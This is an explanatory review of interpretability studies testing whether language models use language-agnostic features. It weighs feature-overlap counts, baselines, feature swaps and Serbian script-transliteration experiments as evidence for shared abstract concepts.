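# Language-agnostic features as evidence that language models represent abstract concepts

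## What the claim says, and what else could explain shared features

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn to predict text in many languages. A model asked in English for the opposite of "small" answers "large". It answers "grand" when asked in French for the opposite of "petit", and 大 when asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes these three prompts. They concluded that it relies largely on the same internal components in all three languages.

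A model could manage the task without any such sharing. It could learn three separate associations, from "small" to "large", from "petit" to "grand" and from 小 to 大, each from text in its own language. Or it could turn all three words for "small" into the same internal representation, a single concept of smallness, apply one operation to find the opposite, and only then choose an English, French or Chinese word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes Claude as sometimes thinking "in a conceptual space that is shared between languages". If that is right, a model should be able to use in one language what it learned in another, and what a researcher finds out about how it works in English may also hold in Chinese.

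### Tokens, layers and features

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens (words, fragments of words or special characters) and gives each a number. "Small" and 小 are different tokens with unrelated numbers, and a longer word such as "contraire" may be split into several tokens.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes this running vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds something to it. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to choose the next token. Only the layers near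 the input and output have to work with the tokens of a particular language, so researchers look for concepts mainly in the layers between them.

The individual numbers in a network, its neurons, rarely have a single clear meaning. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that models represent more things than they have neurons, so they spread each thing over many neurons. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the space of activations (the values inside the network while it processes a text) that respond to a recognisable kind of input.

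A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one way to find them. It is a separate, shallow network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x = b + f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is the strength with which it is present, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part the dictionary doesn't capture. Training penalises the error and also the number or total strength of the features in use, so most fᵢ end up at zero. A feature fires when its fᵢ is above zero. For example, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer of Google's model Gemma 3 27B, with about 10 to 20 active at a time.

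Features have no names, so a language model usually names each one by reading the texts that activate it most and writing a short description, called an auto-interpretation label. A label such as "smallness" is therefore a guess based on examples, which may all be in English.

An SAE describes the contents of the residual stream at one point and leaves open how they got there. The "opposite of small" study uses a relative of the SAE, the cross-layer transcoder, which imitates a step of the computation. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The imitation of the MLP at layer ℓ is the sum

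ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)·a(1) + W(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

where a(k) holds the strengths of the features at layer k, and the weights W(k→ℓ) carry them to layer ℓ. Because the features stand in for the MLPs, researchers can calculate how much one feature raises or lowers another, and draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as nodes and influences as edges.

The graph describes the imitation, though, which may reach the right answer by a different route than the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, where the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. So researchers also experiment on the model itself. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a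 feature's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. Steering adds or strengthens a feature to change what the model does.

### Three claims of rising strength

The phrase "multilingual feature" can refer to three different claims, and much of the disagreement about such features comes from treating evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

The weakest version of the claim is that some features are shared, meaning that they fire on both a text and its translation. A researcher can establish this just by running both texts through the model and comparing the lists of active features. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap (intersection over union), which is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on either. It doesn't measure what the features do.

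A stronger claim is that the feature plays the same role in each language, responding to the same sort of input and pushing the output in the same direction. Such a feature is language-agnostic. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask whether a model uses the same circuit, meaning the group of components that together carry out a task, when two languages use the same grammatical process. Lists of active features cannot answer that, because a feature might fire on both "small" and "petit" but contribute to the answer only in English. The "opposite of small" study shows a similar gap between activity and influence. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues regard as multilingual, 20 fire on all three prompts, but only 10 have enough influence to remain in the trimmed attribution graphs for all three. A feature that drops out of a trimmed graph may still have some influence,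 and the researchers also swapped features inside the model, which is better evidence of whether the features play the same role across languages.

The most ambitious claim is that the feature stands for its content under any wording, script or language, and that the model uses it as such. Only this claim justifies the word "concept", and philosophers dispute what it takes for an internal state to stand for anything. A feature for smallness would have to respond to "tiny" and "not very big" as well as to "small", and to the Serbian word for small in both Latin letters (mali) and Cyrillic (мали). Karne measures such shortfalls by a miss rate, the share of cases in which a feature fails to fire on a rendering of content that it should track. The feature must also stay inactive on other content, since a feature that fires on everything never misses. No finite set of tests can prove that a feature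 works for every wording, script and language, but each new script or paraphrase it responds to makes the claim more credible, while a systematic failure narrows the claim.

A feature could play the same role in two languages without representing the same thing in both. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) considers a model that learns addition in two artificial languages that share no number tokens. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and wrap around like the hours on a clock. Suppose the model's internal state for each number in one language is its state for double that number in the other, so the state for 3 is the state for 6 and the state for 4 is the state for 8. The model can then use the same addition machinery for both languages without error, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). The states it uses for 3 + 4 = 7 in one language are those it uses for 6 +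 8 = 14 in the other. Riemenschneider and Frank count 12,656 relabelings that leave addition intact, including the one that changes nothing. Correct sums and shared machinery therefore don't prove that "three" has the same representation in both languages.

### Rival explanations

If a feature fires on both a text and its translation, a shared concept would explain this, but so would several less interesting things. Experiments can test the predictions of each explanation.

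The simplest alternative explanation is that the texts contain the same tokens. A report on the 2024 Olympics contains "Paris" and "2024" in both English and French, and a feature that only detects the string "Paris" will fire on both. If shared tokens fully explain the overlap, it should be concentrated in names and numerals, shrink for pairs such as English and Chinese, and disappear when the texts have no tokens in common. Identical strings could also lead to shared features through their effect on training. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) uses the term "anchor points" for strings that occur in the training text of both languages; the idea is that they cause the model to align the rest of the two vocabularies. If sharing depends on anchor points, a model whose languages have no tokens in common should develop no shared features. This should be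 true even for two copies of English with different token numbers, a case that Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) constructed in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*.

Shared features could also be generic ones, which fire on a large part of all text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that is active about 40% of the time and becomes more active the further a token is from the beginning. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) sorts such features into types, including position tracking and part of speech. Generic features inflate any count of shared features. If two texts activate 100 features each, and the same 40 generic features are active in both, the Jaccard overlap is 40/160, or 0.25, even if the texts have no content in common. If generic features explained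 all the overlap between translations, unrelated texts would overlap just as much, so the useful measure is how much more translations overlap than unrelated texts do.

Subtracting the feature overlap between unrelated texts does not control for topic. "The volcano erupted overnight" and a French sentence meaning "The volcano has been quiet for a century" have different meanings, yet both may activate features for volcanoes and geology. If common topic explains the overlap, an English sentence should share about as many features with a French sentence on the same subject as with its own translation. Lindsey and colleagues compare translations with unrelated paragraphs, and Karne compares them with unrelated sentences of similar length, so neither comparison separates shared topic from shared meaning. A volcano feature that fires in both languages would still be a useful finding, but it would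 represent much less than what the sentence asserts.

The common code might also be based on English words. The model would convert "petit" into something tied to the English word "small", work with that, and translate the result back, using English as a pivot language. The middle layers should then favour English words even when the prompt and answer are both in other languages. Researchers look for this with the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last one to see which words it favours. The model should also be prone to confusing meanings that share an English word, such as the two senses of "light" that French separates into "léger" (not heavy) and "clair" (not dark). Interventions alone may not rule out a pivot, because features tied to English words could play the same role for every input language. They would count as language-agnostic and still depend on the surface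 form of one language. The code could also lean towards English without consisting of English words, and Brinkmann and colleagues, who argue for shared concepts, think such a bias is likely.

Shared features could also come from translations in the training text, such as those in bilingual dictionaries. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rental listing that describes a Toronto loft in French and then again in English. Bilingual documents make up about 2% of the paper's web corpus, and only 14% of those contain systematic translation. Even so, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023), which calls such accidental exposure incidental bilingualism, found over 30 million translation pairs in the training data of Google's PaLM. A model might learn from such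 pairs that "small" goes with "petit" much as it learns that "salt" goes with "pepper", with no common meaning behind the link. Sharing should then be strong for frequent words in English and French, weak for rare words and seldom-translated languages, and absent from a model trained without bilingual documents. However, evidence of this kind would bear mainly on where the sharing comes from, since people can also learn a foreign word from a dictionary and end up with one concept for both words.

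Finally, a feature may fire in every language without affecting the model's answer. It might register that an adjective of size is present while the answer "large" comes from somewhere else in the network. If so, ablating the feature should leave the answer unchanged, and steering with it should not move the answer towards another size word. A null result would not prove that the feature is unused, because a second feature may carry the same information and compensate for the loss. But even a high count of shared features cannot rule this explanation out, because it records only which features fire.

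## Counting the features that fire on a text and on its translation

If A is the set of features that fire on an English text and B the set that fire on its French translation, the Jaccard overlap of the two texts is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where |A ∩ B| is the number of features in both sets and |A ∪ B| the number in at least one. The score is 0 if the texts have no active features in common and 1 if they have all of them in common.

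Suppose an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 200 features and have 100 in common. The union contains 200 + 200 − 100 = 300 features, so J = 100/300, or about 0.33. An unrelated French paragraph also activates 200 features and has 40 in common with the English paragraph, so the union is 360 and J = 40/360, or about 0.11. In this example, translation adds 0.22 to the overlap expected between unrelated paragraphs.

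The Jaccard index J is lower than the fraction of features two texts share, unless they share all of them. The translated paragraphs have half their features in common, but their J is only 1/3. If two texts activate equally many features and a fraction p of each set also appears in the other, then J = p/(2 − p), so a J of 0.82 requires 90% of features in common. The maximum J is lower when the sets differ in size. If one text activates 100 features and the other 300, J is at most 1/3, which it reaches when all 100 are among the 300.

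### Translated paragraphs in Claude

The "opposite of small" study traced a handful of short prompts. To see how far the result generalises, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and Claude's French and Chinese translations of them. They recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each text, then computed the Jaccard overlap for each paragraph, pair of languages and layer. As a baseline, they computed the same overlap between unrelated paragraphs for each pair of languages.

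Overlap was higher in the middle layers than near the input and output, as expected if the layers at both ends handle language-specific tokens. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet.

The increase in shared features with model size is hard to explain if those features only detect shared tokens, since the two texts have the same tokens in common regardless of the model's size. However, each model needs its own dictionary of features, and a better dictionary for the larger model could produce some of the increase.

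Lindsey and colleagues reason that if the same features fire on translations but not on unrelated texts, the model must represent the input in a format that is unified across languages. This conclusion is a little too strong, because even if none of the overlap were due to a common topic, an overlap well below 1 would mean that the model could still be doing a good deal of language-specific processing alongside the shared part.

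### Why longer texts overlap more

Six months later, two members of the same team reported in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short research notes, that the overlap rises with the length of the text (Jermyn and Gurnee, 2025). They offered two possible explanations. The score might count many activations unrelated to meaning, such as faint misfirings or features that track the position in the text. Or the model might build a fuller representation of the text as it processes more of it, and this representation might be increasingly similar in the two languages.

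Misfirings could easily have such an effect, because the original measurement counted a feature if it fired even once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every feature in a dictionary fires at random on 1% of tokens. The chance that a given feature fires somewhere in a text of 10 tokens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.10. In a text of 200 tokens it is about 0.87. Substituting these values for p in the formula above gives an expected overlap of 0.05 for two short texts and 0.76 for two long ones, although no feature in the example responds to anything. Ecologists have a related problem when they compare lists of species. *Bayes-optimal estimation of overlap between populations of fixed size* explains that estimates of overlap can be badly biased when a survey has missed part of each population. A short text may similarly activate only some of the features that its content could activate.

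To tell the explanations apart, Jermyn and Gurnee measured the overlap between the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then between the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so random misfirings should produce about the same overlap in both places. If the model builds up a common representation over the course of a paragraph, the last sentences should overlap more. The results skewed strongly toward greater overlap in the last sentences.

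When Jermyn and Gurnee repeated the comparison with unrelated texts, the first sentences overlapped more than the last sentences, the reverse of the earlier result. This would be expected if the model's representations increasingly reflect what each text is about, since the representations of two different subjects should then become less similar. The result is also evidence against position features as the explanation for the earlier difference, because they would raise the overlap between any two last sentences, related or not.

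So something other than noise makes translated sentences more alike towards the end of a paragraph. But the original puzzle was about whole texts, where rare activations accumulate from token to token, and a real build-up of content can occur alongside them. Because the sentence test holds length fixed, it can't measure how much each contributes to the rise with length. It also doesn't show what the model builds up. By the last sentence, both versions of a paragraph have established the same subject, people and setting, and features for these may fire regardless of the last sentence's meaning. Comparing the last English sentence with a different late sentence from the same French paragraph would help to separate the effect of this shared context from that of the sentence's own meaning. Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat the note like a few minutes of preliminary results at a lab meeting.

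### How much sharing varies between models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers count shared features in open models, and they find large differences between those models. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) studied five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Each model solved 250 school maths problems separately in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and wrote out its reasoning. The texts are the model's own solutions, so they may not be translations of one another.

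Bogdanov and Huang replayed the solutions through the model, recorded the residual stream, and trained an SAE for each layer that keeps only the 128 strongest features at each token. They measured the shared fraction, which is the number of features active in both languages divided by 128. The same step of a solution comes at different positions in different languages, so they matched tokens by counting back from the end of each solution.

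They also trained a second SAE for each layer, the geometry-invariant SAE of the title. Its training adds a further loss, which for an activation i is

−log( Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) )

Here, s is the similarity between the features of two activations, j runs over the other activations from the same problem, and k runs over all other activations in the training batch. The loss is small when activations from the same problem have similar features, whatever their language or position, and activations from different problems have dissimilar features. The table gives the range of shared fractions across the layers of each model.

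| Model | Problems kept, out of 250 | Shared, ordinary SAE | Shared, geometry-invariant SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 87–96% | 85–94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 13–51% | 24–69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 11–62% | 16–67% |
| Phi-3-mini | 63 | 1–17% | 9–39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 4–6% | 1–17% |

The column of problems kept affects how to interpret the other columns. Bogdanov and Huang kept a problem only if the model solved it correctly, with usable reasoning, in all six languages. If a common code helps a model succeed in every language, the problems they kept are the ones with the most sharing, and the percentages are too high for the full set. Llama's 4 to 6% is strikingly low given that it comes from the quarter of the problems that Llama could solve in every language, and from layers that Bogdanov and Huang chose because activations from different languages looked most alike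 there. However, they report results on a held-out 15% of the problems, which is about nine problems each for Llama and Phi.

Gemma's figures illustrate why a baseline is necessary. Bogdanov and Huang found that Gemma shares about 90% of its features whatever the two problems are, so most of the score must come from features that fire on any worked solution. A shared fraction of 90% is therefore not enough to show an almost complete common code.

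In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) looked for clusters of activations instead of using a dictionary of directions. They think some concepts may correspond to curved regions of activation space, or manifolds, which no single direction captures. They recorded the model's activations on English and Mandarin Wikipedia text, compressed each activation to 50 numbers, and used a clustering algorithm to find dense groups. They then gave each token a degree of membership in each cluster.

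They tested the clusters on 5,000 English sentences with Mandarin translations. For each sentence they added up the memberships of its tokens and rescaled the totals to sum to 1. The "shared mass" of two sentences is the sum, over all clusters, of the smaller of the two values. If an English sentence has 60% of its mass in cluster 1 and 40% in cluster 2, and a Mandarin sentence has 50% in cluster 1 and 50% in cluster 3, their shared mass is 0.5. For the baseline, Specht and colleagues shuffled the Mandarin sentences 200 times, so that each English sentence met unrelated partners. These are averages over all layers:

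| Model | Translations | Shuffled pairs | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

Qwen3-4B has the largest difference between translations and unrelated sentences, but even there unrelated sentences score 80% as high as translations. The largest model has the highest raw score but a smaller difference than the two smaller models in its family. Averaging over layers hides some of the effect, since the difference peaks at 0.08 to 0.12 in early layers of the Llama and Qwen models. A language model that labelled the shared clusters classed many in those layers as semantic, but much of the difference came from clusters without a label. Specht and colleagues suggest that common punctuation and sentence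 structure may account for some of the rest. When they checked the method, typically fewer than half of the tokens belonged to any cluster.

They conclude that sharing depends on a model's training and that not every language model develops it. GPT-2, which learned from predominantly English text, has practically none. But GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than the other models, so its lack of sharing can't be attributed to the language of its training text alone. The comparison between Llama and Qwen at 8 billion parameters is fairer, although these two differ in tokenizer as well as in training text. Its result also matches the maths study, which used a different method and different texts and found far more sharing in Qwen models than in Llama.

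Model size is a weaker predictor than Anthropic's comparison suggests. The difference falls slightly across Qwen models spanning an eightfold range of sizes, and the two Qwen models in the maths study give very similar results. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the smaller model may differ in ways other than size.

### Choices that change the score

All of these figures depend on the dictionary of features as well as on the model. A small dictionary might contain a single feature for dogs, where a larger one has separate features for "dog" in English text and "chien" in French. The larger dictionary would then show less overlap for the same model. Karne varied the size and sparsity of the dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B and found the same ordering of conditions each time, which suggests that comparisons within one study are more reliable than absolute numbers. The method used to train the dictionary also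 affects the overlap. At layer 18 of Qwen3-1.7B, Bogdanov and Huang found that 15% of features were shared when they used an ordinary SAE and 40% when they used a geometry-invariant SAE on the same solutions.

A stricter definition of "shared" can greatly reduce the count. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identifies only 503 language-shared features among 2 million in Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap between languages in these features partly corresponds to how closely the languages are related, and it is high among Romance languages. If the features responded only to content, the overlap should be no higher between Spanish and Italian than between Spanish and Korean, so some of them probably respond to similar vocabulary and grammar.

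Next, someone has to decide when a feature counts as active. Karne's dictionaries use a rule called JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned in training. The SAEs of Bogdanov and Huang keep the 128 strongest features at every token, however faint the weakest of them may be. Either way, the Jaccard overlap ignores strength. A feature with strength 9 on an English text and 0.1 on the French translation counts as fully shared. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) describes a remedy for a similar problem in comparing the tokens of two languages, where rare tokens count as much as common ones:

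J_w = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

In that paper, a and b are a token's counts in the two languages. If they were feature strengths instead, the lopsided feature would add 0.1 to the numerator and 9 to the denominator.

Researchers must also combine the features from many tokens into one set, a step called pooling. Lindsey and colleagues count every feature that fires anywhere in the text, which makes the score sensitive to length. Karne uses only the last token. In his Serbian experiments, the overlap was 0.39 between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Averaging over all tokens ranked the conditions in the same order but separated them less cleanly from their baselines. Using the last token keeps features from accumulating over a long text, but the score then reflects only what the model represents at the end of the sentence.

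Such differences in method may be why the studies disagree about where in a model sharing is greatest. In Claude, sharing peaks in the middle layers. In the Qwen models, Bogdanov and Huang find that sharing rises up to the last layers they examined, while Specht and colleagues find the peak near the input. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations*, which applies SAEs to Gemma 2 2B in five languages, reports that shared features dominate the early layers. Anthropic also counted transcoder features instead of SAE features, and the way sharing changes across layers may differ between the two, even in a single model.

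The choice of baseline may matter most. Subtracting the overlap between unrelated texts removes the contribution of generic features, but it removes the wrong amount unless those texts match the translations in length and language. The score also depends on how often features fire, because common features coincide by chance more often than rare ones. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses Jaccard overlap to compare the features of two dictionaries, therefore includes a baseline of random firing patterns with exactly the same frequencies as the real ones. Researchers who count shared features across languages could use the same kind of baseline.

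### Firing together and working alike

Even with perfect dictionaries and baselines, a count couldn't show whether the model uses a shared feature, or uses it in the same way in both languages. To test this, Bogdanov and Huang took the model's state on a solution in one language, found the features that were also active on the solution in another language, and replaced their strengths with those from the other language. They left everything else unchanged, including the part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture. Then they measured how much the swap changed the model's next-token prediction at the end of the reasoning, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If a shared feature plays the same role in both languages, the prediction should change little.

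High feature overlap did not predict that the swap would do little damage. At layer 15 of Gemma, where 96% of features are shared, the swap changed the model's most likely next token in 63% of cases. Swapping 120 features disrupts a model more than swapping seven, so Bogdanov and Huang divided the divergence by the number of features swapped. The divergence per swapped feature was 0.014 in layers with more than 60% sharing, 0.008 in those with 15 to 60%, and 0.012 in those with less than 15%. This correction is rough because the effects of features need not simply add up, but the results give no sign that features are more interchangeable in layers with more overlap.

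The geometry-invariant SAE is a more direct test because it raises overlap in most of the models by design. It reduced the damage per feature at all 25 Qwen layers, 7 of 17 Llama layers, 7 of 20 Phi layers and none of the 16 Gemma layers. Only the Qwen result is secure. Bogdanov and Huang trained their SAEs on rescaled activations but used unscaled ones for the swaps. When they repeated the swaps with rescaled activations at six layers, the result stayed the same at both Qwen layers but reversed at three of the four Llama and Phi layers. The check produced no valid swaps for Gemma.

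Some shared features seem to carry information about the particular problem. In 12 of 14 comparisons, feature strengths from the same problem in another language did less damage than feature strengths from a different problem. But the most consistently shared features have little to do with arithmetic. Several fire on the full stop or colon at the end of the reasoning. One in Llama fires on the word that introduces the answer, "ist" in German and "es" in Spanish, and on a colon in Chinese. Bogdanov and Huang looked for these features at the token just before the answer, where such markers are bound to be common. A count of shared features gives each of these the same weight as a feature for the quantity the model is working out.

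## Changing script, wording and language while keeping the meaning fixed

An English paragraph and its French translation differ in vocabulary and grammar, and a Chinese translation also changes the script. If a model activates only some of the same features on both texts, counting the shared features doesn't show which of these differences is responsible. Serbian speakers write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed table converts Cyrillic text into Latin without loss, which changes the script but keeps the words, word order and meaning. For example, the word for water, вода, becomes "voda".

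A language model, however, receives the two versions as different sequences of tokens. The tokenizer gives вода and "voda" unrelated numbers, and only digits and punctuation stay the same. If shared features only detected shared tokens, a sentence should have few more features in common with its transliteration than with an unrelated sentence in the other script.

### Thirty sentences in five models

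Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, tested this on five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. He put together 30 triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, each in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. He then listed the SAE features active at the last token of every sentence, in three or four layers of each model.

Averaged over models and layers, the features for the same sentence in the two scripts had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Shared tokens can hardly explain that difference. A sentence and its paraphrase in the same script had an overlap of about 0.54, so changing the script altered the features slightly less than paraphrasing did. Karne infers that the model is more sensitive to word choice than to script. But the difference is small for a sample of 30 sentences,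 and a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning, which a transliteration can't do.

Unrelated sentences had less feature overlap when one was in Serbian and the other in English (0.19) than when both were in Serbian but in different scripts (0.28). Some features therefore seem to respond to the Serbian language in either script. These features count as shared between the scripts, but they don't represent what a particular sentence is about.

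A model might also have seen the same Serbian pages in both scripts and memorised which sentences go together. To check this, Karne compared the original in one script with the paraphrase in the other, a pairing that training text is unlikely to contain, and still found an overlap of 0.47. This is good evidence against memorised sentences but weaker evidence against memorised words, because a model that had learned only individual word pairs, such as вода and "voda", could match a paraphrase across scripts almost as well as within one script.

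Script mattered less in the larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap between identical sentences in the two scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The gap between these overlaps grew from 0.08 to 0.44, a much clearer effect of size than Specht and colleagues found in Qwen models. But part of the trend may come from the dictionaries, which had 65,536 features at every model size.

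### Changing one property at a time

For his larger study, Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated sentences from news reports, children's textbooks and travel guides. Each appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, and Karne added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in each form. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Two native speakers of each language then checked the results. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian as written, and corrected the rest, usually changing one to three words.

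The table gives the mean overlaps over all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. The fourth column converts each overlap J into a number of shared features, using the fraction 2J/(1 + J). This conversion assumes that every text activates 22 features, roughly the average that Karne reports for layer 31.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | In common, out of 22 | Karne's yardstick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
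| Script | A Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 19 | A Serbian Cyrillic sentence and an unrelated Russian one |
| Wording | An English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 | A text and itself (1.0) |
| Language | The same sentence in Serbian Cyrillic and in Russian | 0.50 | 15 | A Serbian Cyrillic sentence and an unrelated Serbian Latin one |
| Script, wording and language | An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 | An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one (0.13) |
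| Everything, including meaning | An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 | 5 | None |

The main comparison for script changes only the script. Its baseline uses Russian, which is also written in Cyrillic, so that only the script stays the same. If features mainly followed the alphabet, the baseline would be higher than the main comparison, but it was far lower. Similarly, the baseline for language compares two sentences that have only Serbian in common. Wording has no such baseline, because two texts can't have the same wording and different meanings, so Karne compares the wording result with a perfect score.

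The rows come from different languages, so comparing them doesn't reliably show which properties matter more. Karne measured the effect of wording in English and the effect of script in Serbian. The paraphrases also keep names, numbers and technical terms, so they don't change the wording completely. Russian and Serbian are related and share many words, such as вода ("water"), so a more distant language in the same script might well score below 0.50.

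English and Russian avoid most of these problems, so their overlap of 0.39 is the most informative figure in the table. The sentences differ in alphabet, vocabulary and phrasing, and only numerals, punctuation and some names are recognisably similar. The overlap rises to 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines. By contrast, the two Serbian versions, which differ in script, stay similar through most of the network and diverge sharply near the output, where the model has to prepare tokens in one alphabet or the other.

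Karne also checked whether differences in tokenization drive the results. Serbian Cyrillic takes about 2.3 tokens per word and Serbian Latin about 2.0, so a Cyrillic sentence is usually a few tokens longer than its transliteration. Sentence pairs with a larger difference in length had slightly less overlap, but length difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap between pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries from another research group, the conditions ranked in the same order, but the overlap between the Serbian scripts was only 0.48.

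### Units that respond to one script

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) took sentences in nine languages with non-Latin scripts, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, and rewrote them in Latin letters with a standard conversion program. They then identified the "language-associated units" (neurons or SAE features) for the native and the romanised text. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the two sets was usually below 0.3, and the overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Removing accents and other diacritics from the romanised text changed many of the units again. Verma and colleagues conclude that models organise their representations around surface form, especially script.

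This looks like a contradiction of Karne's results, but the two studies counted different things. Karne counted every feature active at the last token. Verma and colleagues counted only units that are selective for a language. To find them, they measured how often each unit fires in each language, rescaled these rates so that they sum to 1, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the rescaled rate for language k. A unit that fires equally often in four languages has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. If it fires on 40% of Hindi tokens and 1% of the tokens in each of the other three, the entropy is about 0.33. Verma and colleagues selected units with low entropy. A feature that tracks the same content in every language has high entropy and drops out.

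SAE features also had to meet an even more restrictive condition. Each feature had to fire in at least 98% of the examples in some language and on at least 10% of that language's tokens. A volcano feature fires only on texts about volcanoes, so it fails this test in every language. Features for things found in nearly every sentence can pass, such as those for a script, common word endings or frequent grammatical words. It is much less surprising that these features change with the script than it would be for features that track content.

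The selection procedure could also lower the overlap, because Verma and colleagues ran it separately on native and romanised text. A unit that fires on Hindi equally often in both scripts may be selective for Hindi in the native run. In the romanised run, where every language uses Latin letters, it may also fire on several other languages and so drop out of the set, even though its response to Hindi hasn't changed. Noise in the selection does not fully explain the low overlap, however. When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence and kept the script, the overlap in Llama-3-8B was about 0.60, against about 0.25 for romanised text.

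Karne objects that models rarely encounter romanised text of this kind, so romanising a sentence changes its naturalness as well as its script. Serbs, by contrast, write in both alphabets. Karne described the two as almost equally common in his first study, but in his second he cites an estimate of 70% Latin to 30% Cyrillic. Unlike the Serbian conversion, romanisation can also destroy information. For example, the Chinese words for mother (妈, mā) and horse (马, mǎ) both become "ma" without their diacritics.

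Verma and colleagues use a translation test to argue that too little training on romanised text doesn't explain why models have separate units for native and romanised text. If a model can translate romanised text into English, they argue, it understands that text. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures how similar a translation is to a reference. With Llama-3-8B, Russian scored 0.75 from native text and 0.67 from romanised text, and Bulgarian scored 0.77 and 0.62. The argument is reasonable for these two languages. But Hindi fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and Japanese from 0.67 to 0.14. The model can barely read romanised Japanese, so its Japanese results can't show whether a model that reads both scripts well would still use separate units for them.

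Verma and colleagues write that even highly shared features fail to unify the variants of a language, and they infer that many supposedly language-agnostic representations depend on script. But their overlap diagrams cover only units that had passed the selectivity test and were shared by at most three languages. The sample did not include the features that matter most to Karne's argument, which fire on the same content in every language.

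The overlap between native and romanised text more than doubled from about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B to about 0.25 in the larger Llama-3-8B, although, as Verma and colleagues emphasise, the separation persists. Karne found an overlap of 0.48 between the Serbian scripts in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, so the two sets of results differ less than a comparison of 0.73 with "nearly disjoint" suggests.

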